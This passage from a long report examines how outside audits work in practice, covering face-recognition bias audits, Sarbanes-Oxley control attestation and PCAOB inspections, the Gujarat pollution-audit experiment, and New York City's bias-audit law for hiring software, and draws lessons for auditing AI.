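Raji and Buolamwini think naming several rivals at once was an important part of the audit's design. Some earlier studies had kept the vendors anonymous, so customers and journalists didn't know which companies to question. If one of three named companies publishes a fix, the other two look negligent until they do the same. This is plausible, but without an audit of a single company for comparison, it's unclear whether the companies were responding to competition or to embarrassment.

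### Lower error rates and less harm

None of these studies counted the people whom the products mislabelled in use, so any reduction in harm is an inference. Correct labels can also cause harm. *Saving Face* criticises gender classification for reinforcing stereotypes and excluding people who are neither male nor female. It also mentions transgender Uber drivers who lost access to their accounts because of faulty face analysis. A company that reduces its error rate on gender classification may only make its product easier to sell.

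Police mostly want to identify people, which is a different task from labelling their gender. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied 189 face recognition algorithms, which covered most of the industry. When the software checked whether two photographs showed the same person, it wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm. More accurate gender labels do not prevent wrongful arrests that follow from false matches.

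Audit results also depend on the settings and photographs used. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's product and got 28 false matches with police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80 percent instead of the 99 percent Amazon recommended for public safety. Vecchione and colleagues argue that auditors should test products as people actually use them, and note that some police departments have searched with sketches and photographs of celebrity lookalikes. *Gender Shades* used clear official portraits, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected error rates to be higher on ordinary pictures.

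The companies' remedies also had drawbacks. IBM responded to the audit by building a more varied collection of faces, using photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr. The photographers had allowed others to reuse their pictures, but neither they nor the people pictured had agreed to their use in a face recognition dataset.

A larger change came in June 2020, during the protests over racial injustice in the United States. IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. Those decisions probably did more for people at risk of a false match than any improvement in gender labels. The protests were the obvious trigger, but the companies were also under pressure from campaigners who had been using *Gender Shades* as evidence for some time. Shareholders cited it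 in a letter asking Amazon to stop selling to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, referred to it in letters to three federal agencies.

Later tests still found differences by skin colour. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) reports tests of face detection, the simpler task of finding a face in a picture, on deliberately degraded images. The error measure was 9.7 percent for people with darker skin and 8.5 percent for people with lighter skin. Darker-skinned people had more errors in every age and gender group except women aged 45 to 64. These gaps are much smaller than those of 2017, but they do not show a trend because the task is different. IBM's product has been off the market since 2020, and the 2022 tests are too old to show how the remaining products perform in late 2026. Some researchers now study software that creates faces.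 *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites *Gender Shades* as a reason to examine image generators from Google and OpenAI for similar bias.

### How often audits have consequences

*Gender Shades* was unusually successful. Birhane and colleagues call such results "fairly uncommon" among AI audits, although they give no overall rate. Academics often stopped at publication. Only 14 percent of the abstracts of academic product audits contained the word "accountability", and few of the papers demanded a specific change. The effects of academic work also sometimes took years to appear, so they were hard to see at publication.

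Birhane and colleagues found that audits by journalists had the clearest results. Investigations by the news organisations ProPublica and The Markup helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients. They also preceded a settlement in which the US Department of Justice made Facebook stop using an advertising tool for housing. Foxglove, a non-profit law firm in Britain, also helped overturn an algorithm that had set school exam grades and halt another that sorted visa applications.

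This comparison may overstate journalists' success. The reviewers chose two of the most prominent outlets, and news organisations publicise their successes, while a company that quietly fixes a fault after reading an academic paper leaves no public record. Still, like *Gender Shades*, the successful audits named a target and made a specific complaint. The reviewers judged that the choice of target, the goals and how auditors communicated their results could matter more than the type of auditor or the timing.

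The recruitment software company HireVue commissioned an audit that lacked these features. HireVue set the scope, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the result, which they found too general to support any particular demand. HireVue announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, but only after a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) interprets the same review more hopefully, saying that audits outside universities often lead to significant sanctions. It gives the example of TikTok, which a British regulator fined over its use of children's data.

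### What auditors say they lack

In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), Costanza-Chock, Harvey, Raji, Buolamwini and colleagues surveyed 152 people connected with AI auditing, 56 of whom had worked on an audit, and interviewed leading practitioners. Eighty percent of the auditors had recommended at least one change that the company did not make. This figure doesn't show what share of all recommendations companies rejected.

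Twenty-eight of 43 auditors (65 percent) said they lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and about half said they lacked the power to require changes before release. Fewer said they lacked access to the system's outputs or decisions (40 percent) or to the people who built or ran it (23 percent). About half of the outside auditors reported trouble getting data, whether or not the company had hired them, while auditors inside companies reported none. More access would help many auditors but would not address their most common complaint.

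Of all the respondents, 89 percent agreed that companies act on ethical problems with AI only under public pressure. An internal audit lead at a technology company said in an interview that press coverage was the best way to get a problem dealt with. These are the opinions of people who audit, study or campaign about AI, most of them in the United States, and they may remember companies refusing to fix problems better than companies fixing them without publicity. But their opinions fit how Microsoft and Amazon behaved in the 2019 tests.

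But public pressure depends on publication, and most audits stay private. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, only four shared a link to any results. Several said confidentiality agreements prevented them. Independent auditors can publish more freely but take legal risks. One journalist feared prosecution under US computer crime law for collecting data from public websites. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditors are still short of shared standards, tools and legal protection, and that developers decide who may examine their models. The companies in *Gender Shades* had little chance to keep the auditors out because anyone could buy access to their products.

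## Audits of financial controls and factory pollution: the measured effects

Advocates of AI audits often point to industries where outsiders already check what companies do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts, consumer products or food supply chains. They think the record of other industries gives the public good reason to distrust companies that check their own work. They also argue that AI developers' secrets are no reason to keep auditors out, because companies regularly share confidential information with financial auditors and product-testing laboratories under strict terms.

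These examples show that outside audits are practical, but not that they prevent harm. Enron and WorldCom both had outside auditors before accounting scandals bankrupted them. Researchers have measured the effects of audits on financial controls in the United States and on factory pollution in India.

### Financial controls under section 404

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 in response to those scandals. Section 404(a) requires a company's managers to assess whether their controls over financial reporting work and to tell investors the result. One such control is a rule that the employee who approves a supplier's invoice cannot also pay it. Section 404(b) requires an independent auditor to test the company's controls and report on them, which accountants call attestation.

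Attestation is expensive for small companies, and regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for the smallest ones. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million, according to *Internal Controls* (2013), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office. Managers at these companies still have to assess their controls, but no outside auditor has to check the assessment.

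Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, compared the growth of audit fees from 2003 to 2014 at exempt companies and at companies that needed an attestation. They estimated that exempt companies saved about $388 million from 2007 to 2014. The sample contained 5,302 exempt companies, according to a summary on the legal blog freewritings.law (2018).

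The costs came from companies that wrongly told investors their controls were effective. Ge and colleagues estimated that 9.3 percent of the exempt companies reporting effective controls had ineffective ones, and that attestation lowers this figure to 5.8 percent. Out of 1,000 such companies, auditors would prevent about 35 false reports and miss 58. These are estimates of suspected cases, because nobody can count hidden weaknesses directly.

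A company that does not admit a weakness is unlikely to fix it. Managers who rely on bad inventory figures, for example, may order the wrong stock for years. Ge and colleagues estimated the resulting loss in operating performance at $719 million, nearly twice the fees saved. They also estimated that share prices were slow to reflect $935 million of bad news. Adding the two figures would overstate the total loss, because much of the $935 million is a transfer from investors who bought overpriced shares to those who sold them.

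The comparison is imperfect because companies that hide weak controls may be badly run in other ways that also hurt their performance. Fees are also only part of the cost of an attestation, since employees have to prepare documents and answer the auditor's questions. GAO has found these internal costs hard to separate from other spending, and auditors do not usually bill for attestation separately. GAO also found that complying with the Act costs smaller companies proportionally more.

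Later evidence points the other way. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, exempted a further group of companies with low revenue. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, compared companies below the revenue threshold with companies just above it. They found no evidence that the exempt companies reported more control weaknesses or made more errors in their accounts. The number of reported weaknesses is a poor measure, since a company may find fewer of them when no auditor tests its controls. The result for accounting errors is more persuasive, although errors can take years to be discovered. These companies had also built their controls while auditors were testing them, and may keep up good habits for some time after the audits end.

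Together, the two studies give fairly good evidence that an outside audit makes companies' reports about their controls more accurate. They leave it uncertain whether the audit is worth its price at a small company.

McCallen and colleagues also found that exempt companies rarely paid for an attestation voluntarily, and they infer that these companies did not think it worth the cost. That may be true of most, but a company with something to hide would also go without one. Ge and colleagues point out that shareholders of every exempt company benefited from the savings, while only shareholders of the few that misreported bore the losses. Shareholders could not have known in advance whether their company would be one of those few. In 2013 GAO suggested that the SEC consider making companies disclose whether they had obtained an attestation.

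On 19 May 2026, the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from attestation. The proposal would raise one of the main size thresholds from $700 million to $2 billion, according to a bulletin from the law firm King & Spalding, *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026). About 81 percent of public companies would then need no attestation. These companies account for only 6.5 percent of the value of publicly held shares, according to the SEC estimates in Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*.

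Size is a reasonable test for deciding which companies must have their financial controls audited, because investors in a small company can lose only what they put in. It would work less well for AI, because a small developer's product can harm many people who never invested in the company.

### Inspecting the auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. It inspects the six largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. The inspectors review the files from some of each firm's audits. Their most serious kind of finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means they concluded that the auditor signed an opinion on the accounts or the controls without enough evidence to support it.

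The table gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC). The 2025 figures come from Flook (2026), *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, and the rest come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*.

| Inspection year | Deficient audits, Big Four (percent) |
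|---|---|
| 2020 | 12 |
| 2021 | 16 |
| 2022 | 26 |
| 2023 | 26 |
| 2024 | 20 |
| 2025 | 8 |

Smaller audit firms have higher deficiency rates. In 2025 the rate was 34 percent at BDO and 33 percent at Grant Thornton. Across all the firms it inspected in 2024, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 39 percent of the audits it reviewed.

The PCAOB (2026) found deficiencies in 3 of the 64 Deloitte audits it inspected. Its report explains that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong. The auditor may have reached the right answer without doing enough work. That is still a serious failure for anyone relying on the audit, because the auditor's opinion then gives them little more assurance than the managers' own word.

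*Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a commentary on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, questions the fall from 20 to 8 percent in a single year. It calculates that chance would produce a drop that large about once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14 and 17 percent. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28 to 5 percent.

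Either the firms improved a great deal or the inspectors became more lenient. The SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The PCAOB had published an analysis of the previous year's improvement but did not publish one this time. Firms can also challenge draft findings before the report comes out, and the law keeps those exchanges confidential. The commentary calls its suspicions speculative. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the audit profession's view, interprets the decline as progress in fixing earlier problems and adds that inspection reports are not meant as a complete assessment of a firm.

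Outsiders cannot settle this question from the published rates. They also cannot tell whether the earlier rise from 12 to 26 percent came from worse audits or stricter inspectors. But even under detailed rules, and with an inspection expected every year, the largest audit firms recently failed to support their opinions in about a quarter of the audits checked. AI auditors have no such inspector, although Brundage and colleagues want governments to create one.

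### Auditors whom the client pays

Sarbanes-Oxley restricted the other services that an auditor may sell to a client, but the client still chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The researchers wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

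They do cite evidence from credit rating agencies, which have a similar conflict of interest. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency and found that its surveillance staff judged complex debt products more accurately than the team with closer ties to the business side. Both findings suggest that money influenced the ratings. An experiment gives stronger evidence because the researchers can change how auditors are paid and measure the effect.

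Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment on audits in Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court had ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and sampled the waste water and chimney gases. The results went to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

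The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports.

Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Most of the plants were textile plants, where the sampling and laboratory work for a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, so some auditors were probably writing down readings they had never taken. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry went to court to have the audit requirement abolished, arguing that the regulator did nothing with the audits.

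### Four changes in Gujarat

The regulator agreed to try a different system in 2009 and 2010. The study covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists picked 233 of them at random for the new system, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

1. The research team assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept.
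2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. The plant paid nothing.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

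Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect it. This let the economists compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution under both systems.

| Percent of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73 | 39 |
| Soot and dust just below the legal limit, according to repeat measurements | 19 | 14 |
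| All pollutants: falsely reported as within the limit | 29 | About 5 |

"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7 percent of plants as over the limit for soot and dust, but 59 percent were over it according to the repeat measurements. The auditors seem to have favoured readings that passed without looking too good. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but auditors still reported suspiciously many results just below the limit.

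Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit under the new system than under the old one. This is the study's strongest evidence that the old arrangement caused the false reports, because differences in honesty between firms cannot explain it.

### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. For one common measure of water pollution, a reduction of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre from an average of 191, which would leave an average plant far above the legal limit of 30.

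The improvement came from the dirtiest plants and mostly from cleaner water. The changes in air pollution and in the share of readings within the legal limit were too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. In *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, J-PAL, the research network behind the study, describes the result as a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants, which is more confident than the article supports, at least for air.

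The regulator's penalties explain why only the dirtiest plants responded. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 percent of cases when its inspectors found a plant less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in over 70 percent when the plant was more than ten times over. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. Plants slightly over the limit had less reason to fear an honest report than very dirty plants did, because they could expect little more than a letter.

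The economists introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment could not measure how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can still invent readings. Repeat measurements would do little if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency.

The bonus for accuracy was the only part of the new system that started later than the rest, at the beginning of the second year. The pollution that auditors reported under the system fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had an effect, but something else could have changed at the same time.

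Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the people who repeat the measurements begin to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat's regulator reformed its audits across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee. India's 2025 national rules on environmental audits are weaker on auditor independence. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that plants may hire their own auditors, and that the rules forbid other ties between plant and auditor but do not address the conflict of interest that arises when the plant pays the auditor. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules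 2025* is more favourable and describes the possible random allocation of auditors under the rules as a response to the Gujarat evidence.

### Why more inspections did little

In a separate experiment with the regulator's own inspectors, the same economists tested whether more frequent inspections also help, as they should if plants respond to the risk of punishment. According to J-PAL, 481 of the 960 Gujarat plants in the sample were randomly assigned extra inspections. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that this doubled the inspection rate but improved compliance only slightly.

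The regulator already had a fair idea of where the worst polluters were. It visited half the plants less than once a year, but might make ten visits to those it expected to be dirtiest. Random visits mostly found ordinary violations, which it seldom punished. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published in Microeconomic Insights, explains that an average plant would escape a penalty even if inspectors came every day. The economists used a model of how the regulator and the plants behave to estimate that an inspection the regulator chose to make reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This figure comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experimental result.

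Random assignment helped in one experiment but achieved little in the other because the researchers randomized different things. Choosing auditors at random stops a plant from finding a lenient one, but choosing plants at random ignores what the regulator knows about them. The regulator's knowledge was still limited, because inspectors judged a whole year's pollution from a few visits of about thirty minutes each. The economists expected better measurement to reduce pollution further.

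### What carries over to AI

The finding about payment is probably the one that applies best to AI. An AI developer that picks and pays its auditor creates the same temptation to please the client that textile plants created in Gujarat, where auditors gave in to it despite certificates, time limits and the threat of losing their licences. The effect may be smaller in AI, because a few prominent auditors would have more reputation to lose than Gujarat's dozens of little-known firms competing on price. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets can encourage better work, but see little reason in American experience to rely on this without a regulator.

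Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI. Few people are qualified to audit an advanced AI system, and each needs time to understand how a particular developer works. For financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor to a client for more than one year, so that the client does not have to familiarize a new auditor with its business each time. This could also work for AI, with a levy on developers to pay the auditors.

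Repeat checks depend on two competent people getting nearly the same answer. Instruments can measure pollution, so a college technician could sample the same chimney ten days after the auditor and compare the numbers. Accounts can't be measured this way, but accountants have settled rules about how to record a sale and how much evidence an auditor needs, so a PCAOB inspector can review an audit file and conclude that the auditor did too little.

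Parts of an AI audit can be repeated in this way. A second auditor can compare approval times with release times again, or put the same questions to a stored copy of the model and count the refusals. The auditor needs a stored copy because the developer may have changed the live system within those ten days. But experts still dispute which tests show that a model is safe enough to release, and what result should count as a pass. Even the standards for how developers and outside assessors should work together are still at an early stage, according to Brundage and colleagues.

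Paying auditors for accuracy would do harm if it covered these disputed judgements. Auditors would earn the bonus by predicting what the second auditor would say, and would lose it by giving an unusual but correct warning. A sensible scheme would reward accuracy only on findings that another team can reproduce, and have auditors report their judgements separately, with reasons. Even then, auditors might spend too much time on the work that earns a bonus.

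The economists could also measure the harm itself, or something close to it, because factories pollute every day. Researchers could do the same for frequent AI failures, such as wrong decisions about benefits or loans. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a trial like Gujarat's could show only that auditors report more honestly about the safeguards against it.

The plants cleaned up because an accurate report could lead the regulator to cut off their electricity. India's national scheme may lack that pressure. Nearly half the posts at the state pollution boards were vacant in March 2025, and Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chairman of the board in Bihar, told Mongabay-India that the boards often have to rely on other authorities to close a plant. AI audits will face the same difficulty wherever nobody has both the power to stop an unsafe system and the staff to read the reports.

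## New York City's required bias audits of hiring software

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to enforce a law requiring bias audits of commercial AI. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that helps employers choose among job applicants or among employees seeking promotion. Employers must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The law gives the city's regulator no power to act on a bad result, so employers may keep using the software whatever the auditor finds.

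### What the law requires

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, a classification or a recommendation about a candidate. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its 2023 rules. Software meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. A program that decides which applicants get an interview can therefore fall under the law even if a manager makes the final choice. The law does not cover programs that search a database for people to invite, because those people have not applied yet.

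Before using a covered tool, an employer needs an audit less than a year old. At a minimum, the auditor calculates how often the tool favours people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The employer must post these rates on its website with the number of applicants in each group. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but Local Law 144 does not require employers to offer one.

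The auditor cannot work for the employer or the software vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. There are few other restrictions. DCWP's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says that auditors do not need the department's approval and that a vendor may hire the auditor and coordinate the data. A vendor wants a result that helps it sell the software, so this arrangement has the same weakness as Gujarat's old audit system.

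An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so using one tool for a year without an audit could cost almost $550,000. The law sets no penalty for a bad audit result and, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, "does not require any specific actions based on the results".

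An example in the city's rules describes an imaginary employer that uses software to score 168 applicants for "culture fit". Twelve of the 16 Hispanic men score above the median, compared with three of the 12 Asian women. The employer could publish those figures and keep using the software. Federal, state and city laws against discrimination would still apply, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) does not enforce them, so someone else would have to bring a case.

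### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 200 men and 150 women apply and the software puts forward 60 men and 36 women, the selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8.

- Selection rate for men: 60 ÷ 200 = 30 percent
- Selection rate for women: 36 ÷ 150 = 24 percent
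- Impact ratio for women: 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80

US regulators have long used the "four-fifths rule", under which an impact ratio below 0.80 suggests that a selection method may be discriminating and deserves a closer look. This is only a rule of thumb, since the ratio alone can neither prove discrimination nor rule it out. Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate the ratio but sets no minimum.

The women's ratio in this example is 0.80, exactly at the threshold. If the software had put forward one woman fewer, it would have been 0.78. With so few applicants, a gap of six percentage points or more would occur by chance about one time in five, even if the software treated men and women alike. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, chance would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 times. The ratio is 0.80 in both cases, and DCWP has set no specific requirement for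 statistical significance that would help a reader distinguish them.

The problem is worse for small groups, and the rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In another of the city's examples, the software assesses 2,571 applicants in 14 groups defined by both sex and race. Only the 17 Native American women have a ratio below 0.80, and the auditor could omit it. The exemption is sound because one more selection would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. The employer must still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a determined reader could work out the ratio, but the smallest minorities still get the least protection from the audit.

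The required categories also leave out age and disability. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) notes that the first US federal case about bias in hiring algorithms, settled in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. An auditor who did only what Local Law 144 requires would not have checked for this. The impact ratio also does not measure whether the software picks people who can do the job.

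### Disparities that the calculation can hide

Many tools score each applicant and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample, then compares the shares. This amounts to assuming that the employer will accept the top half of applicants, but an employer with hundreds of applicants for one job will interview far fewer.

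*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a flaw in the impact ratio with two groups that have the same average score, 50, but different spreads. Suppose the scores of 1,000 women have a standard deviation of 6, those of 1,000 men have a standard deviation of 14, and both follow a bell curve. Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews everyone who scores above 65, it will see about 142 men and six women, a ratio of 0.04. An employer that rejected only the lowest scorers would disadvantage the men instead.

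The same researchers looked for this problem in data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company, which had trained ten models to score people from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cutoff. For each model, Filippi and colleagues calculated impact ratios by sex and by ethnicity, once at the company's cutoff and once at the median, which made 20 comparisons. In 16 of them, the two methods agreed on whether the ratio was below 0.80. In three of the other four, the median method, which is the legal measure, missed a disparity that appeared at the company's cutoff. The company's cutoff was in the middle of the scale, however, and the two methods could disagree more often at an employer that accepts only the top few percent.

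Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, a company that sells bias audits, but anyone can check their arithmetic. They suggest averaging the impact ratio over every possible cutoff, or reporting the share of cutoffs at which it reaches 0.80. Both would take account of the top scorers, although an average can understate a large gap at the cutoff an employer uses. If the employer knows its cutoff in advance, calculating the ratio there would be simpler and more informative.

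Pooled data can also hide a disparity. Employers that use the same tool may rely on the same audit, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs, as long as each has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool before. If ten employers share an audit and the tool works evenly at nine of them, the pooled results can hide a disparity at the tenth.

| | Men put forward | Women put forward | Impact ratio for women |
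|---|---|---|---|
| Nine employers together | 270 of 900 | 270 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Tenth employer | 30 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 0.40 |
| All ten | 300 of 1,000 | 282 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

An employer that pools its data with nine others can publish a ratio of 0.94 when its own is 0.40. Pooling is still useful because a small employer may have too few applicants to produce a meaningful ratio alone. The city could continue to allow pooling but require employers with enough data to publish their own ratio beside the pooled one.

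If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. DCWP requires the published summary to explain where the test data came from and why the auditor needed it, but sets no other standards for it. An employer could therefore satisfy the law with an audit of how the software treats invented applicants who do not resemble the people it will screen.

### What job seekers could find

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues tested what a job seeker could learn from the published audits. They trained 155 Cornell students to look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers chose the employers at random from a list of 511, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. They checked everything the students found, then emailed the employers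 to ask whether the search had missed anything.

The students found audit reports from 18 of the employers (5 percent) and notices from 13 (3 percent). Only 11 had published both. The true number of notices may be higher, because employers can send them to applicants by post or email and the students did not apply for any jobs. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

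The students found the search slow and frustrating, and often failed to find the documents after clicking through more than 15 pages of an employer's website. Employers put the documents in page footers, drop-down menus and lists of frequently asked questions, often among similar-looking privacy notices and diversity statements. None of the audit reports explained its figures well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Even an applicant who understood the figures would not know whether human recruiters were less biased, since employers do not have to measure recruiters' bias.

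One aim of the law was to let applicants avoid unfair tools, which would give employers and vendors a reason to improve them. Applicants cannot avoid these tools if they never see the audit results. For the same reason, the audits can have done little to help applicants judge which tools to trust.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

The 95 percent of employers for which the study found no posted audit may include some that were not breaking the law. Some may not use hiring software at all, and others may use it in a way that the law does not cover. An employer that already uses a covered tool is breaking the law if it is still looking for an auditor or is keeping its audit private. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell which explanation is correct. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers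 that comply but not the ones that don't.

The uncertainty comes mainly from the definition of a covered tool, which depends on how an employer uses the software. If an employer combines a program's score with a recruiter's rating of each CV, it needs an audit when the score has 51 percent of the weight but, on the wording of the rules, not when it has 50 percent. Applicants cannot see the weights and have no formal way under the law to challenge an employer's view of whether it is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long statement that it did not think it needed one.

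The published results may also be better than the unpublished ones. The 18 employers had published 13 different reports, because some used the same report as their software vendor. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that the researchers counted were below 0.80, the four-fifths line. But Wright and colleagues report that people in the auditing industry, interviewed for the companion study *Auditing Work* by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that line. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

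These two pieces of evidence conflict less than they seem to. A full audit contains up to 23 ratios for one tool, and a single low ratio means the tool misses the four-fifths line. If the nine low ratios came from nine different reports, most of the published audits would contain one. The auditors were also describing their general experience, and nobody has counted the audits that employers kept private. But at least one employer removed a published report that showed ratios below 0.80 for two groups. The employer did not reply when the researchers asked about the removal, and may have taken the report down because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

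Employers have a good reason to hide a poor audit result, because publishing it can put them in more legal danger than ignoring the law. Publishing a ratio of 0.60 gives rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence for a discrimination case. An employer that publishes nothing risks a city fine, and only if someone discovers that its software is covered. Wright and colleagues suggest that a company's lawyers may well advise it to risk the fine.

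### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem in the audits published by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

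Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the 17 problems the Comptroller called potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted their results. The figure counts problems rather than companies, so it does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The companies came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had made some attempt to comply, and the comparison does not cover employers that published no audit. It does show that DCWP's reviewers missed possible faults even when they had the documents.

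DCWP relied mostly on complaints, but the complaints system barely worked. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two real complaints in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software if they don't know it has ranked them, and even those who know cannot tell whether the law covers it.

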